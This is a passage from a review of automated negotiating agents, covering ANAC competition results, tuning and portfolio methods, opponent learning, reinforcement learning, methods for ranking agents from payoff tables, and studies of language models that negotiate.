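The training set combined 20 opponents with 56 scenarios, giving 1,120 cases. With a one-minute deadline, trying one configuration on all of them would take about 18.5 hours. The optimiser, SMAC, therefore tries each configuration on a few cases and drops it if it does badly. It also predicts which configurations are worth trying next, using features of the case such as the number of outcomes and the opponent's concession rate. In the final test, the three configurations found using these features beat the researchers' hand-tuned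 version by 3.4% to 4.2%, while the three found without them ranged from 0.4% worse to 2.1% better.

That test used 16 other opponents and 28 other scenarios. The configuration that did best in training averaged 0.795, compared with 0.763 for the hand-tuned version. In a tournament with the same 16 opponents, the trained configuration came first, 5.1% ahead of SimpleAgent, which scored 0.756. When the researchers left their own agent out, SimpleAgent won by only 0.01%. The hand-tuned version already scored slightly higher than SimpleAgent, so most of the 5.1% lead came from replacing the hand-tuned settings.

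The winning configuration had an $e$ of 0.00105, an extreme Boulware tactic. By the formula above, $F$ has hardly changed one second before the deadline and falls to half its starting value about 0.04 seconds before the end. The agent still reached agreement in 92% of its negotiations, presumably because its acceptance rule is separate from its offers and loosens after 92.5% of the time has passed. Waiting this long suits a pool in which the other side usually concedes first. The tournament did not include self-play, so it provides no evidence about how two such agents would do against each other.

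Renting, Hoos and Jonker warn that if the training set becomes too diverse, even the best single configuration may not do very well.

### Choosing from a portfolio

An agent with several strategies can pick a different one for each case. In *Algorithm selection in bilateral negotiation*, Ilany and Gal built a meta-agent that uses structural features of the domain to predict how well various strategies would do in a scenario, then uses the most promising one. They report that it outperformed all the finalists of the most recent ANAC. The version they entered in the competition, MetaAgent, drew on agents from earlier years. It was among the top three in 2013 but never won. In the simpler form of the problem that Ilany and Gal studied, the agent has to keep the strategy it chose at the start.

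A portfolio of existing agents may not include a strategy that does well against some opponents. Renting, Hoos and Jonker (*Automated Configuration and Usage of Strategy Portfolios for Bargaining*, 2022) instead used their tuning method to produce strategies that complement one another. The first run looked for the strategy with the best average result. In each later run, a candidate's score in a training case was either its own result or that of the strategy the existing portfolio would have used, whichever was higher. A candidate could therefore improve its score only by doing well where the portfolio was weak. Another program then trained a selector to choose a strategy based on the features of the scenario and the opponent.

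The average utilities with one to four strategies were:

| Strategies | Training cases, perfect selector | Training cases, actual selector | New cases, perfect selector | New cases, actual selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.815 | 0.815 | 0.742 | 0.742 |
| 2 | 0.870 | 0.865 | 0.824 | 0.785 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.869 | 0.832 | 0.776 |
| 4 | 0.879 | 0.868 | 0.840 | 0.784 |

The perfect selector is an upper limit, which the researchers found by trying every strategy in every case and keeping the best result. In the training cases, the actual selector, with three strategies to choose from, achieved 90% of the possible improvement over the single best strategy. In new cases it achieved only 38%, even though the researchers had given it data on the new opponents in advance. It often failed to pick the good strategies available to it.

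Renting and colleagues dropped the fourth strategy, because it had not helped the selector in training, and entered the agent with the other three in a tournament against 16 past ANAC agents. This time the agent had to learn about its opponents during the tournament. It came first with a score of 0.788, 6.2% higher than the 0.742 of its single best strategy. MetaAgent came second with 0.752. The paper reports a 5.6% lead over MetaAgent, but by its scores the lead is 4.8%. The 5.6% figure is the lead over the third-placed agent, the 2013 version of MetaAgent.

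The tournament also shows how much the earlier success of a single tuned strategy depended on its opponents. Renting and colleagues describe their single best strategy as comparable to the agent that had won by 5.1% in 2020. That strategy scored 0.742 here, which would have put it behind both versions of MetaAgent if their scores had stayed the same. This is probably because five of the 16 opponents in 2020 were simple benchmarks, such as a hardliner and two conceders, while all 16 in the new test came from the competition. SimpleAgent took part in both tests, and its score fell from 0.756 to 0.699.

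The portfolio agent also needs at least two meetings with an opponent to measure how much the opponent's behaviour varies. It always uses its single best strategy in those first two meetings, so it would never use its other two strategies if it met every opponent only once.

### Learning from earlier meetings

The 2022 league tested whether agents could learn about their opponents for themselves. The organisers had set the same challenge in 2021, but only two of the eight entries learned anything between sessions, which Renting attributes to complicated rules for storing data. In 2022, each agent negotiated with every other agent 50 times in a row, with a new scenario each time. It was given its opponent's name and could save any data. Eleven of the nineteen agents used this information to change their behaviour.

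Their methods varied. Tjaronchery10Agent refuses to concede in its first few meetings with an opponent, and softens a little if this has not worked after three meetings. SuperAgent divides each session into time slots and records the average value of the offers it received in each. In later sessions, it demands at least that much in the same slot.

ChargingBoul sorts its opponents into classes. After a session, it splits the opponent's offers into an earlier and a later half and counts the different offers in each. If the later half has more, it splits that half again and repeats the count. According to *ChargingBoul*, an opponent that passes this test five times or more counts as Boulware, because its new offers are concentrated near the end. If $k$ is the number of times it passed, ChargingBoul sets its own concession parameter for the next session to

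$$E = 0.2 \times 2^{\,5-k}$$

Each further pass halves $E$, so ChargingBoul concedes later against opponents that concede later. It classes the remaining opponents as conceders if their offers improved over the session and as hardliners if they didn't. It makes no extra concessions to hardliners, on the assumption that a failed negotiation lowers a hardliner's tournament average more than ChargingBoul's. This reasoning applies only to rankings, because a person who needs a deal gains nothing from the other side's poor average.

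To measure the effect of learning, Renting ran the tournament again and erased every agent's stored data after each negotiation. Every meeting was then like a first meeting. The places of the eleven learning agents were:

| Agent | Without learning | With learning |
|---|---|---|
| DreamTeam109Agent | 17th | 3rd |
| LearningAgent | 18th | 7th |
| LuckyAgent2022 | 4th | 2nd |
| Tjaronchery10Agent | 19th | 17th |
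| PinarAgent | 13th | 12th |
| ChargingBoul | 1st | 1st |
| CompromisingAgent | 6th | 6th |
| SuperAgent | 2nd | 4th |
| ProcrastinAgent | 9th | 11th |
| AgentFO2 | 5th | 9th |
| SmartAgent | 8th | 19th |

Five agents rose in the ranking, four fell and two kept their places. DreamTeam109Agent gained the most. Without stored data, it cannot relax its demands with opponents from whom it earned little before, so it starts every negotiation with the same narrow range of acceptable offers. SmartAgent fell eleven places when it was allowed to learn.

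Renting concludes that learning can improve an agent's performance, and notes that the top four agents all learned. But three of those four were also in the top four without learning. The eleven learning agents had an average place of 8.3 with learning and 9.3 without it, while the other eight agents averaged 12.4 and 11.0 in the same two conditions. Part of the learning agents' advantage therefore seems to come from the rest of their design.

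The experiment has two limitations. Renting acknowledges that an agent designed to use stored data may do worse without it than an agent that never relied on it. He also switched off learning for all the agents at once, so an agent's rank may have changed because its opponents stopped learning. Even the agents that never learned changed rank. Erasing one agent's data while the others kept theirs would show how much learning helped that agent.

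Learning also makes the ranking depend on the length of the tournament. The official competition ended after 50 meetings, when many agents were still changing. Renting extended it to 1,000 meetings, which took 342,000 negotiations. The agents' scores changed most before about the 400th meeting, but the small changes after that were still enough to alter some places. AgentFO2 stood out because its results got worse as the tournament went on.

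### Training by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and gradually favours those that lead to higher rewards. For a negotiating agent, the reward is usually the utility of the deal. *An Autonomous Negotiating Agent Framework with Reinforcement Learning Based Strategies* (Sengupta, Mohammad and Nakadai, 2021) describes an agent with a portfolio of strategies trained this way. A neural network classifies the opponent, and the agent switches to a strategy that suits that type of opponent. A separate component periodically decides whether to add new strategies or replace old ones.

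Other researchers train a single network to make all the decisions. An ordinary network needs a fixed number of inputs, so it can handle only scenarios with the same issues and options. *Towards General Negotiation Strategies with End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Renting, Moerland and colleagues, 2024) avoids this limit by representing the scenario as a graph, with a node for each issue and each option. The network applies the same calculation to every option, however many there are.

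They first trained the agent against four simple opponents: a Boulware agent, a conceder, a linear conceder and an agent that makes random offers. Each negotiation used a new random scenario with 200 to 1,000 outcomes and a limit of 40 rounds. The trained agent did well against all four in scenarios it had never seen.

The researchers then repeated the training with agents from the 2022 league added to the pool. The agent did much worse against every opponent, including the four simple ones it had previously beaten. *ChargingBoul* reports that ChargingBoul earned about 0.96 against the trained agent, more than any other opponent in the test. The agent had trained against all of these opponents, and only the scenarios were new.

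Renting and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the network receives only the latest offers and how often each side has proposed each option, which may not be enough to tell the opponents apart. Second, many competition agents play a game of chicken, in which each side waits for the other to give in. To learn to hold out, the program has to refuse many times in a row before refusing brings any benefit, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

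In *Pre-Trained Models and Fine-Tuning for Negotiation Strategies* (2025), Kobayashi and Fujita trained an agent first against randomly chosen opponents, then briefly against a single one. They point out that an agent trained against only one opponent may fit that opponent too closely and has to be retrained from scratch for another. Their experiments used five scenarios and 13 opponents, including four ANAC champions (Agent K, HardHeaded, Atlas3 and AgentGG). They report that the first stage of training carried over well to different opponents, and that the second could give high performance against unfamiliar ones. But the second stage consists of repeated negotiations with the new opponent, so it reduces the training needed to adapt without helping in a first meeting.

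A competition is a better test of unfamiliar opponents, because the entrants cannot train against agents that other teams have not yet submitted. Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026), in *[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*, report that SAC Agent, which uses reinforcement learning, tied for first place among the twelve finalists of the 2025 main league. The task was different from earlier years. One agent, the centre, negotiated with several others in turn, and its score depended on the whole set of deals. A job hunter, for example, received the value of the best offer it had collected. The top three were:

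| Agent | Score as the centre | Score as one of the others | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUFL | 0.714 | 0.084 | 0.399 |
| SAC Agent | 0.733 | 0.064 | 0.399 |
| UFunAtAgent | 0.686 | 0.078 | 0.382 |

SAC Agent shows that a trained agent can do well against opponents its designers did not know. However, it follows a time-dependent concession curve, and the trained model only sets how fast it concedes. RUFL reached the same score by searching a tree of possible future deals.

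Handwritten rules also remain competitive in ANAC's supply-chain league. The 2025 organisers made reinforcement learning easier by providing ready-made training environments. But for the second year in a row, the winners of both tracks relied on task-specific rules instead of complex opponent models, according to Aydoğan and colleagues.

### Why the problem remains

All four approaches prepare an agent for an assumed pool of opponents. Testing the agent on new opponents is useful, but they may closely resemble the old ones. In the portfolio experiment, the training opponents came from ANAC 2014 to 2016, and 14 of the 16 test opponents came from ANAC 2017. An agent that does well on this kind of test can cope with the following year's entrants, but may still fail against a kind of strategy that nobody has submitted. Renting and colleagues acknowledge that their portfolio depends on a training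 set that represents the intended use well.

An agent also has to make its first moves before it knows much about its opponent, and some opponents look identical until it is too late to respond. Stored data about an opponent helps only if the agent meets that opponent again and can recognise it. ANAC 2013 let agents save information between sessions but kept the opponents anonymous, so an agent could learn about the pool of opponents but not about a particular one.

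Even after many meetings, what an agent has learned may go out of date because its opponents are learning too. The portfolio agent updates its data on an opponent only when using its single best strategy, because an opponent may behave differently depending on which strategy it faces. If the selector keeps choosing another strategy, the agent could miss a change in the opponent's behaviour. Renting and colleagues list a related limitation, which is that their method doesn't check whether an opponent has started to exploit the agent.

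An agent can also learn to give way. DreamTeam109Agent becomes less demanding after poor results, while Tjaronchery10Agent starts by holding firm to see whether its opponent will yield. In Renting's payoff table, Tjaronchery10Agent earned 0.898 against DreamTeam109Agent, far above its tournament average of 0.589, and DreamTeam109Agent earned 0.569. The table does not separate early meetings from late ones, but the result is what we would expect from the teacher and learner dilemma. Conceding may still have been right for DreamTeam109Agent, since a deal at 0.569 is better than no deal. But an opponent that knew how DreamTeam109Agent learned would have a reason to refuse its early offers.

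## How should a table of results be turned into a ranking?

Even an adaptive agent does better against some opponents than others, so ranking agents means combining many different results into one order. Even with a complete payoff table, organisers still have to choose what to reward and how much each opponent should count.

### What counts as doing well

The 2022 league had one prize for the agent's own utility and another for the sum of both parties' utilities. DreamTeam109Agent led on both in the official results, but in Renting's rerun the two goals had different winners. The last column of this table follows from his payoff table:

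| Agent | Own utility | Opponents' utility | Sum | Opponents outscored, of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChargingBoul | 0.739 (1st) | 0.696 | 1.435 (6th) | 8 |
| Agent007 | 0.660 (8th) | 0.851 | 1.511 (1st) | 5 |
| MiCROAgent | 0.640 (10th) | 0.515 | 1.155 (15th) | 18 |
| SmartAgent | 0.551 (19th) | 0.362 | 0.913 (19th) | 17 |

Own utility is the natural goal for a person choosing an agent to act for them. The sum of both sides' utilities suits a marketplace operator, who wants both sides to do well. It also suits two people who will be randomly assigned their roles in a rental negotiation, since each can expect the most by agreeing beforehand to seek the highest sum.

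But adding a buyer's 0.7 to a seller's 0.4 assumes that the two numbers measure the same thing, when each scale runs from 0 to 1 only by convention. Ranking by the sum can also reward an agent for giving too much away. AgentFish had the second-highest sum because it left its opponents 0.911 while keeping 0.590. The winner also still depends on which agents take part. Agent007 would have the highest sum in about 70% of the smaller tournaments it could enter, similar to the 68% that ChargingBoul would win if agents were ranked by their own utility.

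Ranking agents by how many opponents they outscored would reward spite, because an agent can win a pairing by keeping its opponent's score even lower than its own. MiCROAgent would beat ProcrastinAgent by 0.104 to 0.085, although most of their negotiations failed. ChargingBoul scored nearly five times as much as MiCROAgent against the same opponent but would lose by 0.490 to 0.683.

### Three agents in a circle

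Pairwise results can form a cycle instead of a ranking. In the rerun, DreamTeam109Agent outscored ChargingBoul (0.797 to 0.705), ChargingBoul outscored GEAAgent (0.785 to 0.630), and GEAAgent outscored DreamTeam109Agent (0.758 to 0.739).

A simpler, invented circle makes it easier to compare ranking methods. Agents A, B and C divide a fixed sum of 1. A gets 0.8 against B, B gets 0.8 against C, and C gets 0.8 against A, while the other side gets 0.2. Two copies of the same agent get 0.5 each. Every method below gives a three-way tie. Then another team enters an exact copy of C, which helps B and hurts A:

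| Method | A | B | Each C | Does the order change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Elo rating | −53 | 53 | 0 | Yes |
| α-rank (share of time) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Copeland's voting rule (wins) | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Maximal lotteries (share) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6, so 1/3 in all | No |
| Nash averaging | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Correlated-equilibrium rating | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |

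The average is easy to understand, and it is the right measure if an agent will meet every entrant equally often. Renting doubts that agents will, so he looked for a better method for the 2022 league but rejected every alternative in the table.

### Elo ratings

Elo ratings come from chess. If agents $i$ and $j$ have ratings $r_i$ and $r_j$, the method predicts that $i$ will score

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}$$

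against $j$, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. After each game, a player who did better than predicted gains points and the other loses them. If we treat the shares in the example as win rates, the ratings settle at the values in the table. They predict that B will score 0.65 against A, when it actually scores 0.2.

Renting rejects Elo because it assumes that skill is transitive (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C) and because copies of an agent affect the ratings. Copies can distort the ratings even when skill is transitive. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats C 90% of the time, but Elo predicts only 63% when the field includes ten copies of an agent of middling strength.

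Elo ratings are also hard to apply to bargaining, because they are computed from wins, draws and losses. If the side with the higher utility counts as the winner, a deal worth 0.8 to each side is a draw, and so is a failed negotiation.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, proposed Nash averaging to deal with copies. They imagine two players who each choose an agent in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Such a game has an equilibrium mixture of agents that no choice can beat on average. If there are several such mixtures, the method uses the most even one. An agent's rating is its average payoff against that mixture. In the example, the mixture gives each agent a third. When the copy enters, the two Cs share C's third, so no agent's rating changes.

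They argue for this on practical grounds. It is often unclear whether two programs that look different behave differently, and a method that ignores copies lets organisers include every entry without first deciding which are redundant.

One of Renting's two objections to Nash averaging is that the ratings can change when someone adds an agent that isn't a copy of an existing one. Lanctot and colleagues showed this with eight programs that play Atari video games. Nash averaging used only four of the 54 games and put four of the programs in a tie for first place. After the researchers added human players and a program that moves at random, a different group of four tied for first, and only one of the original four games was used again.

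The other reason is that bargaining is not zero-sum. Organisers could make it zero-sum by replacing each agent's utility with its lead over its opponent, but this would again reward spite. In Renting's payoff table, this change puts MiCROAgent first, because it outscored every opponent. The equilibrium mixture is then MiCROAgent alone, so the other agents are ranked by how little they trailed it. SmartAgent, which ranks last by its own utility, comes fourth, and ChargingBoul comes eighth. SmartAgent trailed by only 0.025 because most of its negotiations with MiCROAgent failed and both earned very little.

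### α-rank

Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, drop the zero-sum requirement. Their method imagines a population of $m$ individuals that all use the same strategy. Now and then, one individual tries another strategy, which either spreads to everyone or dies out. If the newcomer earns $\Delta$ more than the old strategy, the probability that it takes over is

$$\frac{1 - e^{-\alpha\Delta}}{1 - e^{-m\alpha\Delta}}$$

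The parameter $\alpha$ sets how much earnings matter. When it is large, better strategies usually take over and worse ones almost never do. The ranking orders strategies by the share of time the population spends on each.

In the example with a large $\alpha$, either copy of C can replace A, but only A can replace B, so B lasts twice as long as A on average. Each C lasts as long as B, but the population reaches each of them only half as often as B. The population therefore spends 0.4 of its time at B and 0.2 at each of the others.

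Omidshafiei and colleagues argue that equilibria are a poor basis for ranking because they can be hard to compute, a game may have several, and learning populations often cycle without reaching one. α-rank can handle these cycles and always produces a single ranking for a given $\alpha$.

Renting replies that computing time is not a problem with only nineteen agents. He was also unhappy with how much the ranking depended on $\alpha$. Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend raising $\alpha$ until the ranking stops changing. That may be difficult when there are two pure equilibria, as there were in 2022, because $\alpha$ controls how often a worse strategy takes over by chance, and the time spent near each equilibrium depends on how often that happens.

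The simplest version, which uses a single population, also rewards spite, because a newcomer spreads if it outscores the old strategy when the two meet. MiCROAgent would therefore come first for any large $\alpha$.

### Voting

Lanctot and colleagues suggest treating evaluation as an election in which the agents are the candidates and each task or meeting is a voter. Copeland's rule gives an agent one point for each rival it beats by a majority and half a point for each tie. Maximal lotteries finds an equilibrium mixture, as Nash averaging does, but uses vote margins instead of payoffs. Of the nine rules Lanctot and colleagues compare, only maximal lotteries, ranked pairs and Schulze's method guarantee that adding copies of a candidate cannot change the result.

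That guarantee is weaker in bargaining than it sounds. The table above treats each meeting as a vote for whichever agent earned more, which rewards spite. Having each opponent rank the agents by what they earned against it would make more sense. But then every entrant is also a voter, so adding a copy of C adds a second identical ballot. In the example, the extra ballot makes B the only agent that no rival beats by a majority, so even a rule that ignores copied candidates no longer gives a three-way tie. Lanctot and colleagues chose to let copied voters affect the ranking so that users can give some tasks more weight.

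Voting has the advantage that scores from different tasks do not need to be on the same scale. Each voting rule has known properties, so the organisers have to say which ones they care about. Voting can also predict results well. Lanctot and colleagues ranked human players of Diplomacy, a seven-player game of negotiation and shifting alliances, from 28,049 games and used the rankings to predict the results of 3,000 others. Across fifty such splits of the games, Copeland's rule made fewer errors than Elo, but the Borda count, another common rule, made more.

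Renting objects that votes record only which strategy did better, whereas the payoff table also records by how much. If each of the six opponents that HardHeaded and Gahboninho shared in the 2011 final had voted for whichever of the two scored higher against it, Gahboninho would have won 4–2. One of HardHeaded's two votes would have come from a lead of 0.001 and counted as much as Gahboninho's lead of 0.041 against TheNegotiator. Lanctot and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring the size of the scores may throw away useful information.

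### Ratings from correlated equilibria

Renting considers the method in *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (Marris, Lanctot and colleagues, 2022) closest to what he needed. It uses a correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator picks a combination of strategies at random and privately tells each player which one to use. The arrangement is an equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying. In the "coarse" version, which Marris and colleagues recommend, players must decide whether to obey before they hear their instructions. An agent's rating is its average payoff when the mediator tells a player to use it.

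The recommended method selects the equilibrium that players would lose most by leaving. For the hardliner and the adaptive agent in Nice or Die, this means a mediator in effect tosses a coin to decide which side uses the hardliner and which uses the adaptive agent. The hardliner is then rated almost exactly 1 and the adaptive agent 0.16, but the hardliner's rating is that high only because the mediator keeps two hardliners from meeting.

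Renting rejects the method because real negotiations may have no such mediator. Marris and colleagues point out that a mediator is not always necessary. If players repeatedly adjust their strategies with certain learning rules, their average behaviour comes to resemble a coarse correlated equilibrium. Omidshafiei and colleagues object that such long-run averages reveal little about what players do at any one time. The defence also applies only to players who keep adjusting, not to someone who chooses an agent once.

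### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Outside zero-sum games, the 2022 ratings can change when someone enters a copy, because the mediator's choices spread differently over the larger set of strategies. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, present the first rating for games of any kind that copies cannot change. If $\sigma(a,b)$ is the probability that the mediator tells a player to use $a$ and the opponent to use $b$, the rating of strategy $s$ is

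$$r(s) = \sum_{a,b} \sigma(a,b)\,\bigl[U(s,b) - U(a,b)\bigr]$$

This rating is what the player would gain by always using $s$ instead of obeying the mediator. In an equilibrium it is never above 0, and a rating closer to 0 is better. The method sets the mediator's probabilities to minimize the largest of these gains, then does the same for the remaining strategies.

In Nice or Die, obeying earns 0.58 on average, always using the hardliner earns 0.5, and always using the adaptive agent earns 0.37. Subtracting 0.58 gives the hardliner a rating of −0.08 and the adaptive agent a rating of −0.21. Adding copies of either doesn't change these ratings, so the hardliner still ranks first when there are three hardliners for every adaptive agent, even though the adaptive agent then earns more, as the second section showed.

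Whether a ranking should ignore copies therefore depends on why the copies are there. Two teams may happen to submit similar programs, which is little evidence of how common that strategy will be elsewhere. But if a market really is full of hardliners, a method that ignores their number leaves out what a trader most needs to know. Relatedly, Balduzzi and colleagues concede that Nash averaging takes control away from the user, who may have good reason to prefer other weights.

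Two proposals combine voting with equilibria. *Nash without Numbers* (2026) needs only comparisons, not scores. In a test on Atari games, it gave each program one of four grades per game and found a single strongest program, even when an adversary could choose the games. It avoids the tie that Nash averaging produced, but Renting's objection to discarding the size of the scores still applies. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) starts from several tables of comparisons and looks for the mixture of agents with the best worst-case result across the tables. For bargaining, each table could come from a different kind of scenario, though this method also uses only who beats whom.

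A guarantee about copies may also be less useful when data are limited. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) added eight near-copies to a field of eight simulated agents and measured how well various algorithms ranked the original eight. Errors generally increased, particularly near the top of the ranking.

The choice of method does not always matter. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) compares four ranking methods on a contest in which the players' interests partly conflict. In the full field, one agent came second under a version of maximal lotteries, sixth under Copeland's rule, and joint first under ranked pairs. Among the six finalists, however, all four methods agreed on the top three.

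### Publishing the table and naming the pool

Renting does not find a ranking method that convinces him, and he concludes in his thesis that no single measure is robust in every setting. A practical alternative is to publish the full payoff table and a separate ranking for each pool of opponents that readers might care about. Anyone who knows the share of each opponent in a pool can then use the table to calculate an agent's average, as in the second section.

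Renting's table makes this possible for 2022. The first row below is his own ranking, and the others follow from the table. Each pool gives its members equal shares, and in the last three an agent can meet a copy of itself:

| Pool | First | Second | Third | ChargingBoul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the other entrants | ChargingBoul, 0.739 | LuckyAgent2022, 0.724 | DreamTeam109Agent and SuperAgent, 0.721 | 1st |
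| The four highest-ranked agents | SuperAgent, 0.765 | LuckyAgent2022, 0.751 | DreamTeam109Agent, 0.746 | Joint 5th, 0.718 |
| The four that agreed most often | ProcrastinAgent, 0.973 | LearningAgent, 0.952 | SmartAgent, 0.950 | 11th, 0.832 |
| The six that agreed least often | ChargingBoul, 0.598 | RGAgent, 0.583 | AgentFO2, 0.558 | 1st |

A single ranking doesn't show which opponents each strategy does well against. ChargingBoul is a good choice for someone who expects stubborn opponents, but a poor one against agreeable opponents. SmartAgent is among the best against agreeable opponents, even though it came last in the tournament.

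For this to work, organisers need to run self-play even if it does not count towards the prize, and publish the uncertainty of each average so that readers can recognise ties. Separate tables for different kinds of scenario would also help, since a pool specifies only the opponents and not the scenarios. A competition can still name one winner if the organisers announce beforehand which pool and which goal will decide it.

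## Do language models that negotiate show the same dependence?

Most agents in the earlier sections exchange offers from a fixed list, following rules that someone wrote or tuned for bargaining. Large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, can instead negotiate in ordinary sentences. Such an agent consists of a model and a prompt, the written instructions the model follows. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues call the model a "meta-strategy" because it turns a description of the problem into a strategy.

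In studies from 2025 and 2026, the results of language models that negotiate also depend on the opponent, the role and the bargaining problem. But more capable models tend to do better on average, so part of their ranking stays the same from one opponent to another.

### A competition between prompts

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition at MIT in which people wrote prompts for negotiating agents. The agents all ran on the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. In the preliminary round, 254 agents negotiated the price of a used table. In the final, 197 agents negotiated the price of a used chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. In each scenario, every agent negotiated with every other in both roles, for a total of 180,098 negotiations.

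Another model, GPT-4.5, scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness, such as ambitious opening offers). Vaccaro and colleagues then estimated how the two scores affected what an agent earned. The table gives the effect of ten extra points:

| Scenario | Negotiations that reached a deal | Warmth, all negotiations | Warmth, deals only | Dominance, all negotiations | Dominance, deals only |
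|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 75% | +$1.20 | −$1.20 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Chair | 68% | +$0.60 | No clear effect | +$0.60 | +$0.80 |
| Employment | 69% | +22 points | −7 points | No clear effect | +6 points |
| Rental | 63% | +45 points | −18 points | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Warm agents earned more in all four scenarios because they reached more deals, but they earned less per deal in three of the four. Dominant agents got better deals on the chair and the employment contract, but this clearly raised their overall average only for the chair.

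Vaccaro told MIT Sloan, "Agents that were cold or ruthless tended to perform worse." This result depends partly on what agents earned when they failed to agree, which was nothing in the price negotiations and 500 points in the contract negotiations, where the averages were 1,634 and 1,900 points. If agents had earned more without a deal, reaching extra deals would have been worth less. The effects were also small, since warmth and dominance together accounted for 1% or less of the variation in earnings between negotiations.

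An agent's earnings also depended on its opponent's style. Ten extra points of warmth in the opponent raised an agent's earnings by $2.70 in the table negotiation and by 65 points in the rental negotiation, more than the same increase in the agent's own warmth did. But this does not establish that the best style changes with the opponent, because the analysis adds the effects of the two agents' styles together and so cannot detect whether warmth raises earnings more against some opponents than against others.

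Vaccaro and colleagues found that the rankings settled after about 200 negotiations per agent. The order is therefore reliable for these prompts on GPT-4o-mini, but we can't tell from a single pool how the leaders would do against other opponents. The pool changed even during the competition. Among the 157 people who entered both rounds, prompts became less warm and more dominant on average after the first results came out, although warmth had helped in the first round and dominance had not.

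### Different models as buyer and seller

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, paired models from different companies. A buyer and a seller negotiated how many goods to trade and for what total payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. Each company's models first negotiated against copies of themselves:

| Company | Buyer's average share of the joint profit | Range over three models |
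|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 40% | 38–42% |
| Google | 50% | 44–54% |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 70% | 53–91% |

When a model negotiates with itself, a high share for the buyer could mean that the model is a tough buyer or a soft seller. To investigate this, Liang and Xu paired the three companies' strongest models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, with one another. As a seller, Qwen3-Max kept 27% of the joint profit, the lowest share of the three. Gemini 3 Pro kept 48% as a seller and took 67% as a buyer. Swapping the roles of two companies' models changed the profit split by 7 to 18 percentage points.

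The models' ranking also changed when profit was discounted for delay. In self-play, Qwen3-Max and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash both achieved 98.7% of the possible joint profit, but Qwen3-Max took 3.75 rounds on average and Gemini 2.5 Flash took 2.45. After discounting, Gemini 2.5 Flash led the nine models with 79.3% and Qwen3-Max came last with 50.8%. These figures measure joint profit rather than each side's earnings, but they show the same sensitivity to discounting as the ANAC 2012 agents.

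*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models on problems from business-school negotiation courses. GPT-5 clearly led when price was the only issue, but the leading models were too close to separate when there were several issues. The researchers also tested each model with an extra program that tracked the negotiation and planned each round. With this help, ERNIE-4.5 rose from 12th to 7th on the problems with several issues, and Grok-3 Mini from 11th to 8th. The researchers ranked the assisted models separately, so each model's opponents changed too.

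Their overall ranking gives each model $i$ a single skill number $\theta_i$. When $i$ negotiates with $j$, its expected share of the joint gain is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j+b)}}$$

where $b$ allows for the scenario, the role and who speaks first. As with Elo ratings, a single number per model cannot represent results that form a circle, so the ranking could hide some dependence on the opponent. It also uses each side's share of the gain, so a large share of a poor deal can count for more than an equal share of a good one.

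Some studies avoid the problem of varied opponents by using only one. In 2025, *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* ranked buyer models by their results against a single seller, Gemini 1.5 Pro. The ranking shows which of those buyers did best against that seller, but not whether the order would change with a different one.

### How far capability carries over

The main evidence for a more general ranking of models comes from *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues. In more than 5,000 games with over 30 models, they found that more capable models increased the joint gain and also took more from weaker opponents. Liang and Xu also found that stronger OpenAI models took more from weaker ones. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% of the joint profit and the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2%.

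The advantage may depend on the role, however. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), which tested models including GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 in consumer sales, found that capability made more difference to sellers than to buyers. Qwen3-Max's weak results as a seller also show that a highly capable model can do badly in one role. A trend across 30 models can have such exceptions, particularly among models of similar capability.

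There is less evidence about negotiations with people. Zhu and colleagues had business students negotiate with GPT-5 in 89 completed sessions over a property price and 55 over a job offer. GPT-5 did as well as the students or better, but the study tested only one model and students from one school, so it doesn't establish how models would rank against other people. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people with several language models in the same trading games. People traded only with people, and models with models. The two groups used different strategies but achieved similar total gains, so it remains unclear which would gain more if they traded with each other.

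### The Concordia contest

The Concordia contest of late 2024 was designed to test agents with unfamiliar partners. Its organisers report the results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. All the agents used the same model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the 25 teams' entries differed only in the instructions and code around it.

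The agents faced five kinds of situation in which interests partly conflict:

- merchants haggling over fruit
- friends choosing a pub
- workers deciding whether to strike
- villages negotiating an alliance
- contestants playing games such as the prisoner's dilemma on a reality show

In some scenarios, copies of the entrant's agent made up most of the group. In others, the agent was in the minority among characters the organisers had designed. Entrants did not know the final scenarios or partners in advance.

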